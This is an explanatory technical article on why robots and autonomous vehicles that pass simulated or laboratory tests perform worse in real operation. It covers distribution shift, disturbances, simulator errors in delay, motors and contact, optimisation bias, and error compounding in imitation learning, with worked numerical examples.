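# Why robots that pass their tests fail in real environments: distribution shift, unforeseen disturbances and field testing

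## Test conditions, operating conditions and the terms used to compare them

Engineers develop most robots and autonomous vehicles in simulators, in laboratories and on closed courses, where tests are cheap, safe and repeatable. The machines then operate in homes, warehouses, streets and war zones, where they often perform worse than their test results suggested. Engineers have to work out which differences between the two settings matter, how much each one reduces performance, and whether anyone could have predicted the loss from the test. Roboticists, statisticians, control engineers and vehicle regulators describe these problems in different terms, which only partly correspond.

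### Sensing, deciding and acting

A robot's sensors deliver a reading, such as a camera image or the angles of its joints. A rule called a *policy* turns the reading into a command, and motors carry it out. The resulting action changes the world a little, and so changes the next reading. A robot that works this way runs in *closed loop*. Programmers used to write policies by hand, but many are now neural networks that learned from demonstrations or from trial and error.

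Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe this loop as a "partially observable Markov decision process". The *state* of the robot and its surroundings at any moment includes every position, speed and weight. The robot has no direct access to the state, only an *observation* that its sensors produce from it. The policy picks an action based on what past observations and actions imply about the state. The *dynamics* then determine the next state, and a *reward* scores how well the task is going.

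The loop matters because one error can lead to more. When an image classifier mislabels a photograph, the mistake doesn't change the next photograph. But if a robot arm reaches two centimetres too far, its camera shows a scene that no demonstration contained, the policy chooses a worse action, and the arm drifts further off. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey, gives the standard bound, which goes back to Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Suppose a policy imitates an expert, errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and incurs a penalty of at most 1 per step. Over T steps, its total penalty beyond the expert's can grow in proportion to T²ε rather than Tε. With ε at one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. This is a worst case, and in many tasks small mistakes do little harm, but it shows why a low error rate on recorded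 data is weak evidence of how well a robot will perform in operation. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue on similar grounds that roboticists should judge the competence of the whole system as it operates, not only the accuracy of its learned parts.

### Distribution shift and its kinds

A distribution here means which situations a system encounters and how often each occurs. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution engineers trained or tested the system on and the one it encounters in use.

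Statisticians classify shifts by what happens to the relation between an input x (an image) and the right answer y (what the image shows). Sinha and colleagues illustrate the types mostly with an imaginary delivery drone. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when engineers train the drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly it at night. In *label shift*, the right answers come in different proportions, as when a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians, who look the same as before. In what is usually called *concept shift*, the relation itself changes. If the drone's motors slowly wear out, for example, a learned model of how it responds to commands becomes wrong.

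These categories suit a single prediction model. For a whole robot it helps more to ask which part of the loop has changed.

Glare from a low sun changes the observation by washing out the camera image, but the road and the brakes stay the same. Depth sensors similarly lose readings on shiny or transparent surfaces. According to *Physical AI*, the typical symptom is a correct plan that the robot carries out in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

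Ice changes a car's dynamics, so the same braking command produces a much longer slide than on a dry road. A thin layer of ice may barely change the camera image, so the policy can receive familiar inputs even though the car responds differently to its commands. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the driverless-taxi company's own account of its winter work, describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Waymo also deliberately makes its cars lose traction on closed courses. The account gives no failure rates, so it shows what the company tests for but not how well the cars handle these conditions.

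The task can also change, as when someone asks for a different object or the object is no longer there. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms, describes how policies that score highly on its predecessor, LIBERO, respond to such changes. When the target object was replaced or removed, the arm still went through its original grasp. When the written instruction was replaced with meaningless tokens, the arm moved almost exactly as before. The paper notes that this does not prove the policies had memorised the tasks, but it suggests that a policy can score highly while hardly using its instruction. A less obvious problem is how success is scored. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that counts an insertion as a success once the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

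Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulated humans usually follow preset movement patterns with some basic reactions to the robot, and that a policy may learn to exploit them. For example, a delivery robot trained among simulated pedestrians who always step aside will learn that driving straight on works, but real pedestrians may stop in front of it to film it. People's reactions are part of the dynamics, since they help determine the next state, but they deserve a separate mention because people, unlike ice, adapt to the robot. In war, some of them adapt in order to make it fail.

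### Shifts, disturbances and faults

All the shifts above last at least as long as the task, as when a road is icy for the whole drive. A *disturbance* occurs during operation, such as a gust, a push or one slippery patch on an otherwise dry floor. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a disturbance as an unknown and uncontrolled input acting on a system. It defines a *fault* as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system itself from its acceptable condition. A University of Bergamo lecture on fault diagnosis models disturbances separately from faults and gives wind shear, crosswinds and changes of load as examples of disturbances.

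If engineers tune a drone over a calm suburb and an operator then flies it over a harbour, where the wind is stronger all day, the change in conditions is a shift. A single gust between two warehouses is a disturbance, and a chipped propeller is a fault. Each may push the drone to the left, so an observer could easily confuse them, but they call for different responses. The controller has to recover from the gust within a second or so, and the propeller has to be replaced. The harbour wind persists, so the drone needs a policy that can fly in it or must be kept away.

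These terms overlap. Gusts are disturbances, but a harbour where they are more frequent than in testing also presents a distribution shift. Sinha and colleagues count worn motors as a concept shift, but maintenance staff would log the wear as a fault once it passed a permitted limit.

The timing of a change alone can greatly affect a test result. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* applies *perturbations*, changes that testers make deliberately to see how performance responds. Some are in place before the arm starts and stay fixed throughout, while others occur during the task. (The benchmark labels both "distribution shifts", so readers have to check which kind a given number refers to.) One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the researchers moved the receiving container before the start, but in only 29.2% when they moved it during the task. With camera changes, it did worse when the change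 was present from the start (6.3%) than when it came midway (60.8%). Perhaps a late camera change leaves the arm with a familiar view for part of the task, though the comparison does not isolate the cause. These results come from simulation, but they are enough to show that a test of lasting changes cannot replace a test of sudden ones, or vice versa.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

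Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two quantities with similar names that are often confused. One is the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. It has two main components. The dynamics component is the average difference between the next state the simulator predicts and the actual next state, measured over the states and actions that occur in reality. The perception component is the same measure applied to sensor readings. Simulators make these errors for many reasons, which involve contacts, motors and sensors.

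The term "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, whose researchers in the 1990s bred robot controllers by artificial selection, largely in simulation. In *Noise and the reality gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey bred controllers for a small two-wheeled robot under different levels of simulated noise. The robot's simulated behaviour matched its real behaviour very closely when the noise was realistic.

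The *performance gap* concerns one policy in two environments. Write J(π, M) for the expected return of policy π in environment M, which is the total reward it collects on average over many attempts:

J(π, M) = E [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed over the time steps t = 0, 1, …, T

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The performance gap is then

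G(π) = | J(π, simulation) − J(π, real world) |

If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, and there is no discounting by γ, then J is the success rate. A policy that succeeds in 95% of simulated attempts and 80% of real ones has a performance gap of 15 percentage points. The same subtraction works for any two environments, such as a test track and a city.

A large reality gap can go with a small performance gap, because only the differences that a policy's behaviour depends on affect its performance. Suppose a simulator overstates the floor's grip by half. A cart that moves at walking pace and brakes early will still stop in time on the real floor, but one that corners at the limit of its simulated grip will leave the aisle. This is why Aljalbout and colleagues say that an exact copy of the real world is neither practically achievable nor necessary for successful transfer. Conversely,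 a modest reality gap can ruin performance if the policy earned its high score in simulation by exploiting a small inaccuracy in the simulator.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, the gap does not show whether the robot did better or worse in reality than in the test. It also does not measure how well the robot performs, since a policy that fails everywhere has a performance gap of zero. Aljalbout and colleagues state the objective of transfer as making the gap as small as possible, which taken literally would reward that policy. In practice people want J to be high in the real world, and the gap matters mainly because it shows how far to trust a high J in testing.

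### When only the mix changes

A performance gap can open up without any new situation at all. Suppose a robot succeeds in 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and suppose 5% of the cases in its test are hard. Its score is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.05%

Now the robot goes to a site where 40% of the cases are hard:

0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 60% = 83.4%

The unchanged robot handles each kind of case as well as it did before, but its failure rate has risen more than fivefold, from just under 3% to 16.6%. The performance gap of 13.65 points is the change in the share of hard cases (35 points) times the difference in success rate between easy and hard cases (39 points). A change of mix therefore has little effect on a robot whose success rate hardly varies between conditions.

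The average can also pick the wrong robot. Compare the one above, A, with a steadier robot B:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Test, 5% hard | Use, 40% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 99% | 60% | 97.05% | 83.4% |
| Robot B | 95% | 85% | 94.5% | 91% |

A buyer who looks only at the test score would choose robot A and get nearly twice as many failures. Rankings also reverse in measured results, although in those cases the conditions themselves change, not just their proportions. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the policy FastWAM scores higher than the policy π0.5 under normal conditions (97.8% versus 93.3%) but lower when changes occur during the task (70.1% versus 73.8%).

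*Physical AI* advises reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the overall average. Anyone who has the separate rates can use the sum above to calculate the score for a new mix of conditions. This works only if the rates also hold at the new site, which they won't if its hard cases are hard in some other way. The test must also include enough hard cases. If 5% of 100 attempts are hard cases, the 60% figure is based on five attempts. Reweighting can't account for a condition that never came up in the test, because there is no rate for it.

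### The operating domain

Engineers deal with part of this by stating the conditions a system is designed for, such as places, weather, speeds and traffic. These conditions are the system's *operating domain*, which standards call its *operational design domain*. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, takes its definition from the engineering society SAE and mentions limits of environment, geography and time of day. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only in low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and on well-kept roads. The other is a vehicle that drives only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

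In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft regulations required manufacturers to describe a system's operating domain, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. The description had to cover geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the system would encounter.

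A test score describes performance under stated conditions. Control engineers have long included such conditions in the definition of reliability, which IFAC defines as the ability to perform a required function under stated conditions, within a given scope and over a given period. The claim that "the robot succeeds 97% of the time" is therefore incomplete without the tasks, the mix of conditions and the perturbations involved. The operating domain provides only part of this information, because it defines which conditions may occur but usually not how often. Robot A's test and its later workplace could both lie inside the same domain and still differ in how often each condition occurs.

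BSI (2023) uses a separate term, *target operational domain*, for the real conditions where a system is deployed, and notes that some of them may fall outside the conditions the system was designed for. On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles followed. According to Waymo, its cars can drive in heavy rain, but it may pause service when flash floods are possible. Rain can become a flood during a single trip, so a written limit protects the car only if the vehicle or its operator notices in time that conditions have exceeded it. That November, Waymo acted on the forecast instead. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) reports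 that the company announced a halt to its rides there the day before it took effect, with storms and the year's highest tides expected.

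## How simulators misstate motion, sensing and motors

A simulator computes, many times per simulated second, what a robot's commands do to the world and what its sensors then read. It gets both somewhat wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues write these two parts of the reality gap, the dynamics gap and the perception gap, as

G_dyn = E [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ], averaged over real states s and actions a

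G_perc = E [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ], averaged over real states s

T_sim is what the simulator predicts will follow action a in state s, and T_real is what actually follows. Both are distributions of possible outcomes, since the same push on the same cart doesn't always end in the same place. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and E stands for the average. If the simulator predicts that a command will move a cart 50 cm and the cart moves 46 cm, the average includes a 4 cm error for that state and action. The second formula uses sensor readings, O, in place of next states.

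The average covers only what the real robot did, so a simulator can be accurate on that data and badly wrong in states nobody recorded. This becomes a problem once a learning algorithm starts to explore those states.

Motor errors belong to the dynamics gap in these formulas, because T covers everything between the command and the next state. Aljalbout and colleagues still list them separately, along with errors from the design of the whole system. Another review, *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), instead sorts the field by state, action, transition and reward. The sections below follow a command from the policy to the motors, into the robot's body and back through the sensors.

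### Delay

Many simulators advance the physics only after the policy has returned an action. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that simulated time therefore stops while the policy computes, and each command seems to take effect immediately. A real robot keeps moving while the policy computes, so the command is based on a measurement that is already out of date.

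Suppose a drone flying towards a wall at 10 m/s has learned in simulation to brake as late as possible and stop 0.4 m short. If it decelerates at 10 m/s², it needs 5 m to stop, so it sends the command to brake 5.4 m from the wall. A 50 ms delay that the simulator left out carries it another 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 m before braking begins. This is more than the 0.4 m clearance, so the drone hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. At 5 m/s the same delay adds only 0.25 m, and the drone stops 0.15 m from the wall.

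A 50 ms delay is fairly long for a fast drone. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained its policy with random delays of 4 to 36 ms, during which a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 4 to 36 cm.

A wider safety margin would make up for the lost distance, but delay also disrupts the robot's corrections. Suppose the drone is 10 cm off its line and its controller corrects by 120% of the measured error at every step. With instant feedback, the error goes 10, −2, 0.4 cm and soon vanishes. If each measurement is one step old, the error goes 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1 cm and keeps growing, because the controller is still correcting an error it has already removed. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that policies that were stable in the simulator often began to oscillate and then failed on Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. *E2E-Fly* (2026) reports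 the same oscillation in quadrotors (drones with four propellers), with complete loss of control in the worst cases.

Engineers can measure the delay. Tan and colleagues sent a motor a brief voltage pulse and timed how long the movement took to show up in the readings. The delay was 3 ms for the motor's own control loop and typically 15 to 19 ms for the computer running the policy. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) modelled a delay of 5 ms for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) arrived at 7.5 ms for two other four-legged robots, ANYmal and Tytan. A single figure can still mislead, since the delay may vary from one step to the next.

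### Motors

A policy for an arm or a leg usually outputs a target angle for each joint. A low-level control loop then turns the target into a torque, or turning force:

τ = k_p (q* − q) − k_d q̇

Here q* is the joint's target angle, q its present angle and q̇ its speed. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it like a damper. Simulators commonly use this formula as the whole model of the motor. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) points out that this amounts to assuming the commanded torque appears at the joint instantly.

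In a real motor, current takes time to build up. Gears have *backlash*, a little play that lets the motor turn without moving the joint, and static friction holds a joint still until the torque exceeds a threshold. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the resulting movements as jerky, late or unstable, especially at high speed.

*Actuator Reality Shaping* puts part of the mismatch into one expression. If I and D are the simulated inertia and damping of a joint, and J and d the real ones, the relative error in how the joint responds to torque is

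ΔP(s) = (I s + D) / (J s + d) − 1

where s stands, roughly, for how fast the command changes. For very fast commands the inertias dominate and the error approaches I/J − 1. A joint with twice the inertia the simulator gives it therefore responds with half the expected movement (ΔP = −0.5). For slow commands only the damping matters, so a simulator can be right about slow motions and wrong about fast ones. Friction comes on top of this as a separate disturbance.

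A motor's built-in software adds effects that the manufacturer may not disclose. Bjelonic and colleagues note that drives often smooth their speed readings, removing changes faster than about 25 to 50 cycles per second. On Tytan, built-in compensation for friction and uneven magnetic pull made a motor unit behave as if it had about 50% more inertia than its parts account for. The policy then sends commands that suit the motor it trained with, but the real motor moves differently.

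Errors can also come from the simulator's control code. Tan and colleagues found that position control in Bullet, a widely used physics engine, forces the motor to satisfy its target condition by the end of each time step. Real motors can respond only to their current position, so aggressive control settings that looked stable in Bullet made them oscillate.

The torque of a real motor also levels off as the current rises, and protective electronics cap the current and voltage. Before Tan and colleagues modelled the levelling-off, the real Minitaur often sank to the ground or couldn't lift its feet under controllers that worked in simulation. Drive electronics also pass on commands only in small increments, which leaves a dead zone around zero speed and spoils fine movements.

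### Bodies, contact and power

Once the motors turn, the simulator has to work out how the body moves and what it touches. The main errors that Aljalbout and colleagues list at this stage are:

| Source | Usual assumption | What really happens | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | Links, joints and objects never bend | Frames flex and vibrate under load, and many objects are soft | Unexpected behaviour with soft objects |
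| Contact | Bodies touch at points, with simple friction | Surfaces deform, and contact alternates between sticking and slipping | Grasped objects slip |
| Parameters | Mass, friction and drag have known values | Some are hard to measure, and some change | The robot overshoots or undershoots |
| Integration | Short jumps in time can stand for continuous motion | Each jump adds a small error | Performance declines over long tasks |
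| Battery | Full voltage is always available | Voltage falls under load and with age | Too little torque for the motion |
| Wear and heat | Parts stay as they were | Joints loosen and motors warm up | Performance drifts, and vibrations appear |

Contact is especially hard to simulate because a small error can completely change what happens next. If a simulated foot lands a moment early, it grips where the real foot slides, and the two runs then diverge. Tan and colleagues say that frequent changes of contact greatly amplify the reality gap in fast gaits. For robot hands, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) says that simplified models of soft materials, rolling resistance and multiple contacts lead to policies that never learn to use touch well. Simulators also replace detailed shapes with simpler ones to detect collisions quickly. If the simpler shape of a mug fills in the handle, a policy cannot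 learn to put a finger through it.

Careful measurement improves the parameters only up to a point. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart, weighed the pieces and located their centres of mass, but they had to estimate inertia by assuming that each piece had uniform density. Bjelonic and colleagues measured the inertia of one of Tytan's motors on a bench and then fitted it on the whole robot. For one hip joint, the fitted inertia was about four times higher than the bench test implied. A value that works in one simulator may also not work in another. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, attributes this to differences in how simulators solve the equations of motion.

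Integration error is easy to calculate for a falling object. The simplest method holds the speed constant during each time step and then updates it. After one second of free fall with steps of 10 ms, the simulated object is 4.9 cm too high. Steps of 1 ms cut the error to half a centimetre but take ten times as much computing. Better methods are much more accurate on smooth motion, though an impact in the middle of a step is harder to simulate accurately with any of them.

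Battery charge matters most when a robot works near its limit. Tan and colleagues give the Minitaur's voltage as between 14.0 and 16.8 V, depending on charge. If maximum torque scales with voltage, as Aljalbout and colleagues say, the robot's maximum torque is about a sixth lower on a low battery than on a full one. That loss might make a jump fail, though it would hardly affect a slow walk.

### Sensors

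Simple graphics software treats a camera as a pinhole that records every point of the scene sharply and at the same instant. Real lenses produce flares and coloured fringes, and many image sensors read out one row after another, which skews fast-moving objects. Some newer simulators trace rays of light and render shadows and materials much more realistically.

Simulated depth sensors usually report the exact distance to each surface. Real ones round their readings, return no data in the shadows behind edges, and suffer interference from ambient light. Simulators typically model lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as infinitely thin rays, but a real beam widens with distance, and the signal it returns depends on the surface's material and the angle. Motion sensors drift slowly, and satellite positioning becomes inaccurate when signals bounce off buildings. A policy trained on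 cleaner data may rely on visual or geometric details that look different in reality.

Many simulators add random noise to the sensor readings, usually drawn independently for each reading from a bell curve (a *Gaussian* distribution) of fixed width. A policy trained on this noise can learn to rely on averaging, which doesn't remove errors that the readings share. If a distance sensor has independent errors of about 1 cm, averaging 100 readings reduces the error to about 1 mm. But if sunlight pushes all 100 readings 1 cm in the same direction, the average is still 1 cm off. Real errors are often correlated in this way, and they also depend on the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as its speed, its temperature and the surface in view.

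Giving a controller more sensor data can make it perform worse on the real robot. Tan and colleagues trained some controllers on four readings of body tilt and rotation, and others on those four plus the angles of the eight motors. The controllers with twelve inputs scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. The team suspects that with more inputs, the combinations of readings on the real robot are less likely to resemble those in training.

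### Communication, safety stops and resets

Simulators can also differ from real robots in their communication and safety software. Messages that always arrive in a simulator can get lost on a real robot, and many robots slow to a stop after a long enough interruption. A policy trained without such stops may respond badly when the connection returns. Virtual walls, which keep a real arm away from people and equipment, are often missing from the training environment, so the policy may keep pushing against them on the real robot. Bjelonic and colleagues avoid one version of this problem by running the same joint-limit protection in the simulator and on the robot.

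Simulators can also start a robot in states that are impossible to set up in reality, such as the middle of a stride. Miller and colleagues started each attempt in Spot's training at a random speed of up to 1.5 m/s forwards or backwards, with the joints already moving. Such starts give the policy varied practice, but they also make the mix of situations in training different from the mix in use. Rewards can have a similar flaw, since a simulator records every collision exactly and a real robot may not detect a light one.

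### How much single sources matter on real robots

Engineers can find out which simulator errors matter by leaving one effect out of the simulator, training a policy and running it on the hardware. Tan and colleagues did this for the Minitaur's trotting gait with three groups of 100 controllers. The first group trained in the basic simulator, the second with random pushes added, and the third with random pushes, a realistic motor model and delay. The team picked the three controllers in each group with the best simulated scores and ran each one three times on the robot. All the chosen controllers did well in simulation, but only those from the third group did about as well in reality. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay was enough to make the controllers fail on the robot.

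In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison on ANYmal, whose joints are hard to model because they contain springs. They trained a neural network on data from the real joints to predict the torque that a command would produce. Its average error was 0.74 N·m, against 3.55 N·m for a model that assumed an ideal motor. Policies trained with the network walked and ran on the robot. Policies trained with the ideal motor model, or with one the team built by hand from the motor's known physics and control code, couldn't take one step without falling.

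*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific result, from a 32 kg six-legged robot with waterproof seals in its joints. Static friction in its lower-leg motors was 0.98% of maximum torque, compared with 0.13% in the Go1, a popular four-legged robot. Removing the seals cut the friction by 70%, which suggests they were the main cause. A policy trained without static friction could walk backwards on the real robot but fell when it walked forwards, while one trained with static friction walked steadily and climbed stairs. The paper covers a single robot and doesn't give success rates, but the difference it describes is large. The policy trained without static friction also performed best of all in a second simulator, so testing there, a common precaution, can mislead.

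Other effects are smaller. *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019) trained policies for a small quadrotor and measured how far it strayed from its intended position. The average was 0.19 m with realistic motor lag in training, 0.21 m without the lag and 0.24 m without sensor and motor noise. The errors had a standard deviation of about 0.11 m, so the 2 cm difference from motor lag is modest, though the drone trained without lag often overshot. For Spot, Miller and colleagues adjusted the simulator's joint friction and its limits on torque and speed together, and the robot's top sustained speed rose from 3.7 to 5.2 m/s. The policies trained before and after this adjustment both swung the legs too slowly, because the simulator left out limits on how much power the robot could distribute to its motors.

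These results probably differ because the robots have different margins for error. If a hovering drone responds a little late, it drifts and comes back, but a trotting robot may already be falling. Applying a ranking of causes from one kind of robot to another would be a mistake.

Randomly varying the simulator during training, known as *domain randomisation*, doesn't automatically make up for an effect the simulator leaves out. For *KlaskTron* (2026), a platform on which robots learn by competing against each other, policies transferred to the hardware when the simulator used a learned motor model without randomisation, while policies that relied on randomisation with idealised motors failed. Hu and colleagues used randomisation successfully, but only after adding static friction to the properties they varied.

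Engineers can tell the causes apart by playing the same commands on the robot and in the simulator and comparing the motions. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) finds a robot hand's delays by shifting one recording in time until it best matches the other. *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025) reports that friction, by contrast, resists slow movements, so the joint reaches its peaks late and reverses less sharply.

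### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

Simulator errors are more likely to hurt a trained policy than to help it, because training keeps whatever behaviour scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 policies that would each succeed 70% of the time in reality. Their simulated success rates are each off by a random amount, typically 5 percentage points and as often too low as too high, so the scores are right on average. But the engineer picks the policy with the best simulated score, which will typically be about 86%. The performance gap for that policy is 16 points. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the "Simulation Optimization Bias" and warn that the resulting behaviour can damage the robot.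 Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can produce a larger gap than picking the best of 1,000, because it adjusts the policy step by step towards behaviour that the simulator scores too highly.

In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a policy with direct control of a robotic fish's tail learned to command a rapid oscillation that the real motor can't reproduce. The simulator modeled the water reliably only for moderate movements, and training did not discourage more extreme ones. To fix this, the team let the policy choose only a few settings of a regular swimming motion. The team is cautious about how far the result applies, since it never ran the unrestricted policy on the real fish.

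*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a different type of simulator, a neural network that learned to predict the motion of an ANYmal robot from recordings. The audit's rebuilt versions of this simulator predicted new recordings accurately. Policies trained in them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the learned simulator, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. The learned simulator missed these falls because none of the 10,000 rows in its recordings showed one. The failed policies had also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the original developers' policy. A dynamics gap averaged over those recordings would have looked small because they contained only good walking.

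*A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) observed that simulators tend to be accurate for slow, stable gaits and wrong for very dynamic ones, but that none came with an estimate of its own accuracy. Some researchers therefore used a few real trials to learn which behaviours the simulator gets right, and searched only among those. This method rules out any behaviour the simulator gets wrong, including some that would work well on the robot.

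Making the simulator more realistic instead can also cause problems. *Too Much of a Good Thing* argues that realistic constraints can stop a policy from exploring enough to learn. Hu and colleagues had this problem with their six-legged robot. When they put the measured static friction into the simulator, the robot stood still throughout training, probably because friction prevented the small, erratic movements with which learning begins. It learned to walk only when they varied the friction between zero and slightly more than the measured value, so it sometimes practised with less joint friction than the real robot had.

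## How learned robot policies break when the camera, the robot or the scene changes

Many robot policies are trained by *imitation learning* rather than by trial and error in a simulator. People operate the robot by remote control while it records its sensor readings and their commands, and a neural network then learns to produce the same commands from the same readings. These recordings contain no simulator errors, but they cover only the situations the operators encountered, usually with the cameras and the arm in one arrangement. Small errors by the policy can lead the robot into situations the recordings don't cover. The recordings also often don't determine which features of a scene the policy should respond to, so it may learn to rely on one that changes at the next site.

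### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the T²ε bound mentioned earlier. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains only on recordings of the expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for why its penalty can grow with the square of the task's length T. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step while in familiar situations, and that one error puts it in a situation missing from the demonstrations, from which it never recovers. It incurs a penalty of 1 for that step and every step after it.

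The first error comes at step t if the policy gets the previous t − 1 steps right and step t wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). The policy then loses T − t + 1 of the T steps. Its expected penalty is

Σ ε (1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), summed over t = 1, …, T

If εT is small, the factor (1 − ε)^(t−1) stays close to 1. The numbers of lost steps run from T down to 1 and add up to T(T + 1)/2, so the total is roughly εT(T + 1)/2, or about εT²/2.

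With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy makes an error in 9.5% of attempts and loses 51 steps on average when it does, so the expected penalty is about 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps nearly doubles the chance of an error and about doubles the average number of steps lost after one, so the expected penalty rises almost fourfold, to about 18.8.

The bound for 100 steps, T²ε = 10, is about twice the 4.9 because it allows for errors at the worst possible time. The error rate ε is averaged over all the steps of the task, so a policy that errs at the first step in 10% of attempts, and never at any other step, also has an ε of 0.001. Each failed attempt loses all 100 steps, so the expected penalty is 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks reach this bound.

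The total penalty can't grow quadratically forever, because a penalty of at most 1 per step adds up to at most T over T steps. With ε = 0.001, the quadratic bound exceeds T after 1,000 steps, which a robot receiving 20 commands per second reaches in 50 seconds.

### Training on the policy's own mistakes

The penalty is smaller if the policy has learned what to do after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to teach this. The robot runs its current policy, and an expert supplies the right action for every situation it gets into. Those examples join the training data, the policy trains again on the whole set, and the cycle repeats. The error rate ε then covers situations the policy itself gets into, not only those the expert visits.

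To see how this changes the bound, let the learned policy control the robot for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Raising t from 0 to T hands all T steps from the expert to the policy, one at a time. Each handover can reduce performance only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step, which happens with probability ε on average. Let u be the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The T handovers together then reduce performance by at most uTε.

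If a mistake adds 1 to the total loss and the expert can correct it immediately, the bound for the 100-step task falls from 10 to 0.1. If each mistake adds 5, the bound is 0.5. But if the robot drops a glass, no later action can undo the mistake, so u can be as large as T and the bound is T²ε again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also concludes that, in the worst case, asking an expert for corrections does no better than behaviour cloning.

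More recent theory is more favourable to behaviour cloning on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a version that uses a *logarithmic loss*. Instead of counting wrong actions, this loss penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the paper's bound is

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

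D measures how much the policy's complete attempts differ from the expert's, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the training could choose from. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It does not explicitly include the task's length T. T could still affect the bound through |Π|, for instance if the robot had to learn a separate rule for every step, but a network that uses one rule throughout avoids this.

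The older bound, T²ε, still holds, but it grows quadratically with T only if ε stays fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so ε can fall as T rises even with the same number of demonstrations. If the expected number of errors per attempt, εT, stays at 0.1, doubling the length of the task doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it, and the chance of making any error hardly changes. But all of these results assume that the robot works in the environment where the experts demonstrated the task, so they give no guarantee if the camera moves.

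### Equal scores from different cues

Suppose a robot is trained to pick up a soup can, and in every demonstration the can stands to the left of a milk carton. One network learns to recognise the can by its label, and another learns to reach to the left. Both succeed every time if the can is also on the left in the test, so repeating that test cannot distinguish them. If someone swaps the two objects, the second network picks up the milk.

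Many policies fit the training data equally well, and which one training produces can depend on details such as the random numbers used at the start. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in 2020.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Several of these models succeed in 94% to 98% of attempts on LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks. Adding distracting objects to the table lowered success only slightly for five models, but moving the target object lowered it much more. The team concludes that the models had memorised where objects usually stand.

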